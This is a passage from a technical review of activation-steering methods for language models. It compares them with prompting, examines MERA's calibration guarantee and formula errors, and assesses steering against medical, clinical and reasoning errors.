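Even a steering method with few side effects has to be compared with a well-written prompt. Wu and colleagues compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The trained methods used 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. The model then had to follow everyday instructions while including the concept in its answers. The table gives the average steering score, from 0 to 2, and the AUROC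 for detecting the concept in text.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

ReFT-r1, a new method from the same paper, trains one vector both to detect a concept and to make the model produce it. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but nearly the worst steering vector. This supports Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for reading a property is often not the best one for steering. LiSeCo may have the same weakness because it pushes activations along its probes' weights. However, it adjusts every push and acts at many layers, so the linear probe's score of 0.098 doesn't apply to it directly.

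Wu and colleagues' conclusion that steering is far behind prompting and fine-tuning holds for simple vectors, but they classify LoReFT as fine-tuning even though it edits activations. If LoReFT counts as steering, the best steering method matched prompting on the 2B model. On the 9B model, prompting scored well above it (1.07 against 0.77), presumably because larger models follow instructions better.

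Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because the features had poor labels. They labelled the features of Gemma 2 9B by matching them with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, and kept only the best matches. For several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so some of the gain may come from easier concepts. They concede that prompting will be hard to beat, since developers train these models to follow prompts, and they describe feature steering as a controlled form of damage. They also found that the AxBench judge had given some texts on the right topic a concept rating of 0. A small trial with Danish students didn't find clear evidence that the judge favours particular methods.

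A more important objection for detoxification is that AxBench tests only adding concepts. Macocco and colleagues confirmed that prompting and fine-tuning beat steering at adding concepts, in both relevance and fluency, but all three steering methods they tested were better at removing toxicity. Several of the researchers work at Apple, where AcT was developed, but their result on prompting agrees with the LinEAS experiments, in which asking for non-toxic text usually made the output more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

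The result on fine-tuning is less convincing. Macocco and colleagues trained for only 30 steps, with settings they had chosen on the concept task. Fine-tuning with the toxicity classifier as the reward beat LinEAS on the TET prompts in all four models, though the same classifier was used to measure toxicity.

They also found that instruction-tuned models are hard to steer. These models followed the prompt almost perfectly, but steering barely raised their concept ratings. Both AxBench models were instruction-tuned, which may explain part of the gap, because such models are the easiest to prompt and the hardest to steer. Steering also tended to be less effective in larger models. Nearly all deployed chatbots are large and instruction-tuned, so good results on small base models may not carry over to them. Steering worked better on toxicity, usually reducing it at least mildly.

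Goyal and Daumé add that AxBench rewards a model for mentioning a concept even where it makes no sense, and doesn't measure whether related behaviour stays the same. Practical uses of steering usually require changing one behaviour and nothing else.

Herbster and colleagues tested selective honesty steering in response to AxBench. They blame earlier weak results mainly on poor training examples and badly chosen layers, and their own methods made models much more honest. But the experiments don't show that steering beats prompting. Llama 3.3 70B was more honest with an honest system prompt and no steering than with a dishonest system prompt and steering. Steering was useful with the dishonest prompt because somebody else had written it, so an operator who controls the prompt should try improving it first.

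## How does steering against errors differ from steering against toxicity?

Steering against errors can use the same formula as steering against toxicity, but the probe and the guarantee differ. LiSeCo's probe predicts how toxic a text is, and its guarantee covers the probe's score for each activation. In MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention), by Hedström and colleagues, the probe predicts how wrong the model's answer will be, and the guarantee covers the accuracy of the answers, which is much closer to what an operator wants. But MERA's guarantee holds only on average, for one model and one task, and its safety margin is half the size that the proof requires. In the experiments, MERA greatly improved accuracy on simple classification tasks, though many of the gains are about what the model would get by merely switching to a more common default answer.

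### How MERA works

A classifier can detect toxicity from a model's output alone, but not correctness, because the answer "spam" is right for one message and wrong for another. MERA therefore needs questions with known answers, and it learns from the mistakes a particular model makes on them.

Hedström and colleagues run the model on up to 3,000 training questions and record its activations at every layer, along with the error of each answer. To compute the error, they rescale the probabilities of the labels that the task allows so that they sum to 1, then subtract the correct label's probability from 1. A confident mistake therefore counts for more than a hesitant one. For example, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "spam", 0.2 to "ham" (a legitimate message) and the rest to other tokens. The rescaled probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, so if the message was ham, the error is 0.75.

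The activations come from the token where a valid label first appears in the model's free response. For Llama and Gemma, activations at this token predicted errors at least as well as those at the last token of the prompt. Hedström and colleagues also tried sparse-autoencoder features in place of Gemma's activations, but these took a lot of compute and predicted errors no better.

Next they train an error estimator for each layer:

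p(h) = w · h

Unlike LiSeCo's probe, the error probe has no sigmoid, so it estimates the error directly. It is trained with Lasso regression, which penalises large weights and sets most weights to exactly zero, so steering used on average only 3 to 5% of the features at a layer.

Given a threshold α for the predicted error, MERA applies the smallest shift that meets it:

θ = ((α − w · h) / |w|²) w  if w · h > α

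θ = 0  otherwise

This is the same push that LiSeCo uses, with α as the boundary. MERA applies it at every layer and every token, including the prompt tokens, which worked better than steering only the best layer or only the generated tokens. The estimators were trained on a single token position, but in tests on four combinations of model and task, they predicted the error about equally well from other positions.

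The paper also gives a formula for the steering strength, and that one contains a sign slip:

λ = max(0, (α − w · h) / |w|²)

Suppose |w| is 1 and α is 0.4. An activation with a predicted error of 0.7 should move by −0.3 along w, but this formula doesn't move it. An activation with a predicted error of 0.1 needs no steering, yet the formula moves it by +0.3 and raises its predicted error to 0.4. Replacing "max" with "min" fixes the mistake. The paper's version for a probe with a sigmoid has the same mistake, and also subtracts p(h) where it should subtract w · h. The two-case formula for θ is correct, so it is a better starting point for implementing MERA.

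The last step is to choose α. Hedström and colleagues set aside a calibration set of 250 labelled questions, or 210 for the MMLU tasks. They measure the model's accuracy on these questions without steering, then with steering at each of ten values of α between 0 and 1. A value passes only if it raises accuracy by more than a safety margin b, and MERA uses the passing value with the largest gain. If none passes, it leaves the model unsteered for the whole task. Calibration took between ten minutes and an hour on their hardware. After that, steering requires little more computation than one vector addition per layer and token.

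### Deriving the margin

Even if steering doesn't change average accuracy over many questions, it will appear to help at some values of α on a set of 250, and picking the best of ten values makes a chance gain more likely. The margin should be larger than any gain that chance could plausibly produce.

Its size comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For N independent measurements that each lie between 0 and 1,

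P(|average − true mean| > b) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nb²)

The operator tries K values of α and wants all K averages to be within b of their true means, with probability at least 1 − δ. The chance that at least one of them misses is no more than the sum of the separate chances, so it is enough if each misses with probability at most δ/K. Setting 2 exp(−2Nb²) equal to δ/K and solving for b gives

b = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2N))

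With K = 10, δ = 0.01 and N = 250, ln(2K/δ) is 7.60 and b is √(7.60/500), or 0.123. Steering has to raise accuracy on the calibration set by more than 12.3 percentage points to pass. With 210 questions, the required gain rises to more than 13.5 points.

These margins are too small because Hedström and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality for values between 0 and 1 to changes in accuracy, which range from −1 to +1. On each question, the change d is −1 if steering spoils a correct answer, 0 if it makes no difference and +1 if it corrects a wrong one. Rescaling d to (d + 1)/2 fits it into the range from 0 to 1. The inequality then puts the average of the rescaled values within b of its true mean, and therefore the average of d within 2b of its true mean. The correct margins are 24.7 percentage points for 250 questions and 26.9 for 210. Treating the steered and unsteered accuracies as two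 separate estimates doesn't avoid the doubling, because each can be off by b.

With the correct range and the published margin, the inequality allows up to a 30% chance of a miss for each value of α. Summed over ten values, these chances exceed 100%, so the calculation gives no guarantee.

MERA is probably safer than that, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which steering flips every answer. If steering changes one answer in five, and its changes are as likely to help as to hurt, the measured gain has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a gain of 12.3 points by luck is extremely unlikely. If steering changes half of all answers, the standard deviation is 4.5 points and the chance of such a gain is about 0.3% for each value of α. Across ten values the chance is up to 3%, somewhat more than the 1% that δ allows.

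A better test would ignore the questions on which steering changes nothing. Suppose steering corrects 20 of the 250 answers and makes 2 correct ones wrong. The gain of 7.2 points is below either margin. Yet if corrections and new errors were equally likely, at least 20 of the 22 changes would be corrections only about 0.006% of the time, or 0.06% after allowing for ten values of α. The setting would easily pass this sign test. The test would also fit the method, since Hedström and colleagues allow any valid bound in place of theirs.

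They instead suggest choosing α on one part of the calibration set and checking it on the rest. That wouldn't help here, because with an even split the corrected margin would grow from 24.7 to 29.1 points. Halving the data widens the margin more than testing a single value narrows it. At δ = 0.01, an even split narrows the margin only when there are more than 200 candidate values.

The margin also limits where MERA can be useful. A model that is already 90% accurate can gain at most ten points, so no value of α can pass. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 4,200 labelled questions under the published formula and about 17,000 under the corrected one.

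### What the guarantee covers

Hedström and colleagues state the guarantee as

P(Δcal(α*) > ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where α* is the chosen threshold, Δcal is the gain on the calibration set, and ε is the smallest gain worth having, which they set to 0. Read literally, this guarantees nothing new. MERA has already measured the gain on the calibration set, and it chooses α* only if that gain exceeds ε + b. The proof in the appendix is about expected performance on new data from the same source, which is the useful claim. With a valid margin, the claim would be that MERA either leaves the model unsteered or raises its expected accuracy on new questions, with a probability of at least 99%.

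That doesn't mean a steered model has a 99% chance of being better than the unsteered one. If an operator calibrated MERA on 1,000 tasks where steering never helps, up to ten could pass by luck on average, and steering would be useless or harmful in every task that passed.

The guarantee also applies only to an average. If steering corrects 40 answers and spoils 10, accuracy rises, but ten people get a wrong answer that would otherwise have been right. The guarantee holds only if the new questions resemble the calibration set, so it doesn't cover an operator who calibrates on news headlines and then uses the model on legal contracts.

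Within those limits, MERA's guarantee, unlike LiSeCo's, accounts for everything that can go wrong between the activation and the text, because calibration measures the answers themselves. If the error estimator is inaccurate, or the direction it uses doesn't affect the later layers, accuracy won't rise and MERA will most likely abstain. The estimator doesn't have to be linear either. Hedström and colleagues outline a version that uses a neural network, in which the gradient of the predicted error replaces w. The shift then reaches the threshold only approximately, but the accuracy guarantee still holds.

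### LiSeCo and MERA compared

| | LiSeCo | MERA |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A property of the text, such as toxicity | The model's errors on one task |
| Labels | A classifier's scores for a collection of texts | Correct answers, compared with the model's own responses |
| Threshold | The operator sets it | Calibration chooses it |
| Direction | Can lower or raise the score | Only lowers the predicted error |
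| Where it steers | From about layer 8 upwards, at the token being generated | All layers and all tokens |
| When it abstains | For an activation already within the limits | For such an activation, and for a whole task if no threshold passes |
| Guarantee | The probe's score for each altered activation is within the limits, whatever the input | Average accuracy on similar questions rises, or the model stays unsteered, with a chosen probability |
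| Effect of a bad probe | The guarantee holds but says little about the text | MERA usually leaves the task unsteered |

A comment's toxicity doesn't depend on which model processes it, so Cheng and Amo Alonso could label their comments once and use them to train probes for three models. Errors, however, depend on the model as well as the question. An operator who replaces the model can keep the correct answers to the questions, but has to collect new responses, retrain the error estimators and calibrate again.

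The threshold also has a different role. An operator who sets LiSeCo's limit to 0.1 wants a toxicity score below 0.1, so it is disappointing that the text doesn't match that request. MERA's α is chosen because it gave the best accuracy on the calibration set, so an α of 0.3 doesn't need to correspond to a true error of 0.3.

The two guarantees also suit different needs. LiSeCo's suits an operator who needs a rule to hold for every activation, even when a user is trying to break it, and who can accept that the rule doesn't cover the generated text. Someone who runs the same task thousands of times and cares about the total number of mistakes, such as a company that sorts incoming messages, is better served by MERA's, although it guarantees nothing to the sender of any single message.

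A deeper difference is what the model is steered towards. Most ordinary text is non-toxic, so many outputs are acceptable when a model is steered away from toxicity. Steering away from "wrong" identifies the right answer only if there are two options. With four, moving away from one wrong answer can lead to another. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that errors take many forms and may not correspond to a single direction.

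MERA's developers expect that it could also reduce toxicity, given suitable labels. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues have since tried this, and they object that MERA treats the text it should protect and the text it should steer towards as the same, which often isn't true.

### Did earlier work offer guarantees?

Hedström and colleagues call MERA the first method with a provable guarantee of reducing real errors. They place it alongside three earlier works that they say showed the value of guarantees for binary properties, though only LiSeCo really fits that description.

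*Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* describes in-context vectors, another of these methods, as directions computed from differences between activations. Nothing in that procedure limits where a steered activation will land. In their appendix, Hedström and colleagues list the method among those that find a steering strength by exhaustive search.

The remaining one, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), studies a puzzle-playing network with 1.29 million parameters rather than a language model. In the game, the player pushes boxes around a grid until each is on a target square. Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, which way the network would later push a box from there. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and not at all, so this property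 isn't binary either.

To test whether the network relies on these plans, they raised a probe's score for a different direction to a chosen value α, using the smallest change that would do it:

h′ = h + (max(0, α − w · h) / |w|²) w

Here "max" is correct because the aim is to raise the score. MERA's misprinted steering strength is the same expression, although MERA aims to lower the score. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the competing directions to zero.

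The formula, like LiSeCo's, guarantees the probe's score, but its effect on the network's behaviour has to be measured. F1 measures a probe's accuracy by balancing missed cases against false alarms, and the last column gives the share of cases in which the network's behaviour changed as intended.

| Probe predicts | F1 | Behaviour changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86% | 49% |
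| Direction of the player | 72% | 7% |
| Next box to move | 74% | 6% |
| Next target to fill | 54% | 5% |

The best probe's success rate rose to 82% when Taufeeque and colleagues counted success with any one of the three alternative directions that didn't lead to an obvious dead end. The network seems not to follow pushes that would ruin the puzzle. When they stopped enforcing a poor plan, it usually found a better one and followed it. They chose α by trial, since high values made the network move at random and low values often had no effect. The Sokoban work has the same activation-level guarantee as LiSeCo, but it gives good evidence that the guarantee doesn't carry over to behaviour. The probe for the next box to move has an F1 of 74%, not far below the 86% of the probe for each box's direction, but steering with it changed the network's behaviour as intended in only 6% of cases, compared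 with 49% for the box-direction probe.

### Results on five tasks

Hedström and colleagues tested MERA on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The tasks were to answer yes/no questions about financial headlines, detect spam in text messages, classify the sentiment of financial texts, and answer high-school and professional questions from MMLU. They read each answer both as the most probable valid label directly after the prompt and as the first valid label in the model's free response, giving 60 combinations of task, model and reading method.

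They report a score that runs from −1 to 1. If steering raises accuracy from A to A′, the score is the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(A′ − A) / (1 − A)

If accuracy falls, the score is instead (A′ − A)/A, the share of the original accuracy that was lost. Rises from 50% to 75% and from 90% to 95% both score +0.5.

MERA raised accuracy in 24 of the 60 combinations, left it unchanged in 34 and lowered it very slightly in two. The best score was +0.87, which base Llama and instruction-tuned Qwen both reached on spam detection. On MMLU, only three of the 24 combinations improved, and the best score was +0.33, for instruction-tuned Llama on the high-school questions. Hedström and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the tasks, the number of possible answers and overlaps in meaning between those answers may explain the weak results on MMLU.

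MERA's clearest advantage is avoiding severe failures. Its lowest score was −0.01, while scores ranged from −1.00 to +0.79 when "Think before you answer." was added to the prompt and from −1.00 to +0.88 with a fixed vector from a logistic probe. MERA's method of setting the strength also works with other directions. On the yes/no task with base Llama, a contrastive vector scored −0.05 by itself and +0.52 when MERA set the strength. However, MERA can also miss improvements. With the logistic probe's direction, it prevented the severe failures but abstained in the case where the fixed vector had scored +0.88.

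The comparison isn't entirely fair to the fixed vectors. MERA had 250 labelled questions on which to choose its threshold, while Hedström and colleagues used the probe vectors without tuning them. The error estimator's weights were too small to have much effect when added to the activations, so its fixed version usually scored close to zero. A more informative baseline would try ten strengths of a fixed vector on the same calibration set and apply the same margin. Without it, the experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from adjusting each shift rather than from tuning and being allowed to abstain. A later method for steering towards correct answers, *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), again chose the strength by trial, testing twelve values on a validation set.

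### Corrected answers or a new default?

The highest scores come from tasks in which one label is much more common than the other. The appendix reports how common each label is, how accurate each unsteered model was, and how much steering changed its accuracy. Together, these figures suggest that some models gave the more common label nearly every time after steering. Hedström and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and their tables don't prove it.

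The table compares the steered accuracy with the share of the most common label in the dataset, using the label directly after the prompt.

| Task | Model | Unsteered accuracy | Steered accuracy | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Llama, base | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Spam | Qwen, base | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Spam | Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Yes/no | Llama, base | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
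| Yes/no | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Yes/no | Gemma, base | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Yes/no | Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment | Gemma, base | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Sentiment | Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| High-school MMLU | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

The evidence is strongest for spam. Six of the twelve unsteered accuracies on this task are exactly 0.108 or 0.892. A model that gave the same answer to every message would get one of these two scores if 27 of the 250 test messages were of one kind and 223 of the other. Instruction-tuned Qwen started at 0.108, which suggests that it always chose the rarer label. Steering raised its accuracy to about 0.888, one message short of what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label. No steered model scored above 0.892 on this task.

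On the yes/no task, "No" is the right answer 67.5% of the time. MERA improved eight of the twelve combinations, and six of those ended between 0.68 and 0.70.

The last two rows of the table don't fit this explanation. Qwen's 0.72 on sentiment and Llama's 0.46 on high-school questions are well above the score for always giving the same answer. In these two cases, steering must have either made the answers depend more on the question or brought out a distinction that was already present inside the model but didn't show in its answers.

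A better default still helps the operator, who gets fewer wrong answers. But the operator could achieve it much more simply by adding a constant, chosen on the same calibration set, to the score of one label. It would also be misleading to say that the model had been steered away from its mistakes if the content of the message no longer affected the answer. Hedström and colleagues report that MERA corrects more answers than it spoils, but this doesn't rule out a change of default, because switching every answer on the spam test would correct 223 and spoil 27.

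Several checks would settle the matter:

- **Accuracy for each label.** A model that always gives the same answer is right on every message of one kind and wrong on every message of the other, so the average of the two accuracies is 0.5.
- **A constant added to one label's score.** If this matches MERA, the error estimator has contributed nothing specific to the question.
- **The ranking of messages.** Steering that really improves spam detection should make the model assign higher spam probabilities to spam than to ham more often than before. A constant shift leaves this ranking unchanged.

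Another way to avoid the problem could be to choose α during calibration for its effect on the average of the two labels' accuracies. The margin would have to be wider, because only about 30 of the 250 messages have the rarer label. Hedström and colleagues similarly suggest that future work could calibrate on F1 instead of accuracy when some labels are rare.

### Gains that are too small for the margin

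Of the 26 combinations with a nonzero score, ten correspond to a change of less than 12.3 points on the test set. Such small changes should be rare if MERA steers only after a gain of more than 12.3 points on the calibration set.

The result for instruction-tuned Gemma on sentiment is the hardest to explain. The model scored 90.0% on the test set without steering, so steering could have added at most ten points there, and Hedström and colleagues report a gain of about two. The calibration questions may have been somewhat harder, but the steered model would have had to answer nearly all of them correctly to pass. On the high-school questions, instruction-tuned Qwen lost about one correct answer in 210 under steering that should have passed a 13.5-point margin. Differences between the calibration and test questions can explain some of these cases, but probably not all ten.

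The paper's tables are also inconsistent. Nine combinations have a score of zero, but the table of accuracy changes shows results for them ranging from a four-point loss to an eight-point gain. This may be because some figures come from runs with a looser margin. The summary charts, for instance, use δ = 0.05, which lowers the margin to 10.9 points.

Neither this nor the missing factor of two casts much doubt on the largest effects. Twelve of the test gains are between 30 and 78 points. If the gains on the calibration sets were similar, all twelve would exceed even the corrected margin, so accuracy very probably rose, whether through better answers or a better default.

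## Which errors does steering correct?

Steering corrects some errors, mostly ones where the model could already have produced the right answer, and it often spoils about as many answers as it corrects. One explanation is that wrong answers may have little in common, unlike abusive texts, which share features that a probe can learn whatever their subject. The model may lack a fact, which steering along one direction can't supply, or it may draw a bad conclusion from good facts, misread the question, or abandon a correct line of reasoning halfway.

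The effect of steering depends on the kind of error. Sadeghi and Becker asked three models 4,000 factual questions and steered them towards answering "unknown". On questions the models had got wrong hesitantly, steering raised the share they declined to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points, while steering in a random direction raised it by 1 to 9. On questions they had got wrong confidently, steering raised it by only 2 to 5 points. But declining to answer is easier than answering correctly, and the evidence on correcting errors is more discouraging.

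### Slips on medical questions

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, a study by Ming Liu of Amazon, concentrates on what should be the easiest errors to correct, those on questions that the model usually gets right. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 10,178 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, ten times each, writing out its reasoning. Liu sorted the 34,532 wrong responses into groups:

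- **Overthinking (31%):** the model answered the same question correctly in at least six of its ten attempts.
- **Knowledge deficit (21.5%):** the response contains a false medical fact.
- **Reasoning break (34.5%):** the facts are mostly right but the logic fails.
- **Unclear (13%).**

"Overthinking" is a misleading name for this group of errors, which are occasional slips. The definition also requires a response of more than 200 tokens, but over 99% of wrong responses are that long.

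A linear probe distinguished overthinking from the other two kinds of failure with 71.6% accuracy. This is plain accuracy, although the abstract calls it balanced accuracy, and always predicting "not overthinking" would have scored 66.7%. The probe identified only 34% of the overthinking responses, which lowers its balanced accuracy to 62.3%, so the signal is real but weak. A probe that compared overthinking with correct responses did better, at 81.5%.

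Liu then tried 29 configurations of fixed steering on 1,273 new questions, varying the vector, the layers, the strength and the number of directions. None raised accuracy by a statistically significant amount from the unsteered level of about 65%. The paper summarises the effect as roughly zero, but seven configurations significantly lowered accuracy, by 3 to 12.1 points. In the other 22, the change was between −2.6 and +1.8 points, within the margin of error. Each test could have missed a gain of a point or two. Nine configurations on Qwen2.5-7B also made no significant difference.

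In one typical configuration, steering corrected about 142 answers and spoiled about 144 that had been correct. Some of these changes would have happened without steering, since the model's unsteered accuracy varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs. In the runs that Liu examined more closely, a third to a half of the steered answers were the same option. Shifting answers toward one option may have helped MERA on the spam test, but it helps little on an exam whose correct answers are spread over several letters.

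### Does the error direction overlap with what the task needs?

Liu suggests that steering failed because the error direction is entangled with the computation that produces right answers, so any steering disturbs both. The main figure supporting this explanation is an 88% overlap between the vectors for three kinds of failure and their average. To get each vector, Liu subtracted the mean activation of the failed responses from that of the correct ones and scaled the result to length 1. A vector's "specificity" is the share of its squared length perpendicular to the average. It was 0.119, which leaves 88% along the average.

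This number doesn't measure overlap with anything the task needs. If three vectors of length 1 all have a cosine similarity of c with one another, their specificity is

2(1 − c) / 3

The average similarity in Llama was 0.82, which gives 0.12. The specificity therefore only restates that the three failure vectors resemble one another.

The resemblance between Llama's three vectors suggests that its errors share a direction on average, so the variety of their causes can't fully explain why steering failed. Steering also failed in Qwen, where the three vectors were much less alike, with an average similarity of 0.34. Pushing Llama's activations along the shared direction, from wrong towards right, caused the largest loss, 12.1 points.

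Erasure provides a better argument for entanglement. Liu removed each activation's component along the overthinking direction at layer 16, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points. On a subset of 300 questions, it fell by 3.9 points, while removing ten random directions, one at a time, raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average. Liu calls this method LEACE, but it is a simpler projection, and the true LEACE map remains untested. The model evidently uses something along the overthinking direction to answer correctly. As Liu acknowledges, the direction might share space with the necessary computation or be part of it.

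Liu also steered refusal with the same code, to check that the failure wasn't a bug. The unsteered model refused 4 of 50 borderline requests, and the best setting raised this to 9. Steering away from refusal had no clear effect. Seven requests drew more refusals when the model was steered towards refusal than when it was steered away, and none drew fewer, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.008). This shows that the code can influence the model, but five extra refusals is a small effect, and it came from steering at later layers and mostly higher strengths than in the medical experiments.

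The refusal vector's specificity of 0.999 is weak evidence for Liu's proposal that high specificity may be a sign that steering will work. Liu measured it against the average of the three medical failure vectors, and almost any unrelated direction, even a random one, would score as high. A more plausible reason for the difference is that a model usually decides whether to refuse in its first few words, whereas a medical answer depends on many steps of reasoning. A probe at the end of the question, before the model started to answer, detected overthinking with a balanced accuracy of only 54.4%, so most of the signal appears while the model is writing.

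### Missed hazards in clinical messages

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a much wider gap between what a probe can detect and what a model writes. They gave 400 patient messages and case descriptions to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and 144 of these contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. A linear probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model's responses identified only 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%). The probe detects hazards rather than errors, but a disagreement between the probe and the model's answer would suggest an error.

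The 53-point gap that Basu and colleagues report between knowledge and action is overstated, partly because it is the difference between an AUROC and a detection rate, which are different kinds of measure. Their keyword search also missed responses that recommended urgent action in other words, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined search raised the detection rate to 72.9%.

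The makeup of the dataset also made the probe's task easier. One physician wrote half of the cases, and 66% of those contained a hazard, compared with 6% of the real messages in the other half. A probe that recognised only which half a case came from would have an AUROC of about 83%. The probe on the first layer reached 96%, so the wording of the messages probably accounts for most of the probe's success. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model had detected the hazard and failed to mention it.

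Basu and colleagues steered with the mean activation of detected hazards minus that of missed ones. At strength 1, this vector corrected five misses and turned five detections into misses, about the same as a random vector. At strength 10, it corrected 19 of 79 misses and lost 4 of 65 detections. Even this result may be too favourable, because they tested the vector on the same cases they had used to compute it. The comparison also leaves out new false alarms among the 256 harmless cases, so a vector that made the model report hazards more often, whether or not they were present, would appear to correct errors.

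Steering with sparse-autoencoder features corrected no errors and caused no new ones, even with random features. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the change. A result of exactly zero could also mean that the intervention wasn't working, and they ran no test like Liu's refusal test to rule that out.

### Inference-time intervention and truthfulness

The best-known attempt to steer models towards the truth is inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li, Oam Patel and others introduced in 2023. It works on attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. The method trains a linear probe on each head to distinguish true from false answers, then selects the heads with the most accurate probes and adds a fixed vector along each probe's direction to that head's output.

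The original work made answers more truthful, but truthfulness is a narrower target than correctness. The usual test, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions. These errors have a common cause, and the right answer is often in the model's training data too, so avoiding them resembles steering a binary property more than correcting a medical diagnosis does. Still, when Liu steered Llama with a difference-of-means vector for truthfulness on 417 of these questions, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 3.1 points, and none of the gains was statistically significant.

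### Manifold-Guided Attention Steering

A fixed vector pushes on every step of a solution, including the correct ones. Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, try to act only when the reasoning starts to go wrong. Their method, MAGS, also steers attention heads, and has four steps:

1. The model solves each training problem up to eight times. Li and colleagues keep the problems that it solved correctly at least once and wrongly at least once.
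2. For each problem and head, they subtract the head's average output in correct solutions from its average output in wrong ones. Both averages come from the same problem, so its subject largely cancels out.
3. They find the few directions that best account for these differences across problems. These form the head's error subspace.
4. While the model writes, they measure how far the head's output lies from the average correct output within this subspace, and correct it if the distance is too large.

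Let a be the head's output, μ its average over correct solutions, and B a matrix whose rows are the error directions, with length 1 and at right angles to one another. The squared distance and the correction are

d = |B(a − μ)|²

a′ = a − αBᵀB(a − μ)  if d > τ

With α = 1, the correction makes d exactly zero and changes nothing outside the error subspace. Like LiSeCo's guarantee, this one applies to activations, but MAGS moves the output to the centre of the correct region, while LiSeCo stops at the boundary. Using several directions also allows for several kinds of error.

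The trigger also responds to some outputs that are not errors. Because d is a squared distance, an output unusually far from μ on the side away from the errors triggers a correction too. The threshold τ is a percentile of the distances in correct solutions, so some tokens in correct solutions will always exceed it. At the 95th percentile, for example, a typical correct solution of 200 tokens would trigger about ten corrections per head.

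The table shows accuracy on two sets of maths problems (MATH-500 and GSM8K) and two sets of programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP). ITI (inference-time intervention) uses vectors derived from correct and incorrect solutions.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | Llama, ITI | Llama, MAGS | Gemma 4 E4B, unsteered | Gemma, ITI | Gemma, MAGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 53.0% | 61.4% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
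| GSM8K | 86.0% | 85.5% | 86.7% | 89.9% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| HumanEval | 56.1% | 57.3% | 60.4% | 56.0% | 46.3% | 60.4% |
| MBPP | 56.2% | 54.8% | 57.4% | 58.7% | 55.7% | 60.4% |

MAGS improved on the unsteered model in all eight comparisons, but by only 0.7 to 5.2 points, and the 95% confidence intervals with and without MAGS overlap every time. Overlap doesn't rule out an effect, and a test that compared the two answers to each question would be more sensitive. The largest gain, on MATH-500 with Llama, comes from the best of six settings tried on the same 500 problems. The other settings scored between 49.2% and 53.0%, all above the unsteered 47.8%, so MAGS probably does help there, but by less than the table suggests. It was also much less fragile than inference-time intervention, whose accuracy fell as low as 21.4% at high strength.

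### Do adaptive methods escape the negative result?

Liu's 29 configurations all use fixed vectors, so their results don't rule out success with methods such as MERA and MAGS that adapt to each activation. Liu also tested two adaptive approaches.

In the first, a correctness probe controlled whether steering was applied at each token. On 300 questions, steering at every token with the same kind of vector lowered accuracy by 8 points, while four gated versions changed it by between −3.0 and +2.7 points, none of them significantly. The gate prevented most of the damage but didn't produce a reliable gain. It wasn't very selective, because the probe was trained on the last token of finished responses and rated 93% of the tokens in unfinished ones as more likely wrong than right.

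The second approach trained a small neural network to move overthinking activations towards the average correct activation, computing a different change for each one. It raised accuracy on the full test from 66.8% to 69.7%, correcting 140 answers but making 104 correct answers wrong (p = 0.025). This is the only significant improvement from steering in Liu's medical experiments.

Adaptive methods are therefore a small exception to the negative result. On multi-step reasoning problems, they gain a few points at most, and it isn't clear that adapting to the activation produces these gains. MAGS has a trigger, but it also differs from the fixed methods in where it steers and how it finds its directions. Running it with the trigger always on would show how much the trigger contributes. Nobody has yet tested MERA or MAGS on Liu's medical questions.

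When Llama answered each test question ten times and the most common answer was taken as final, accuracy rose by 7.4 points to 72.7%. The model could often produce the right answer, and repetition found it more reliably than any of the steering methods, though it took ten times as much compute.

### MERA's rule applied to toxicity

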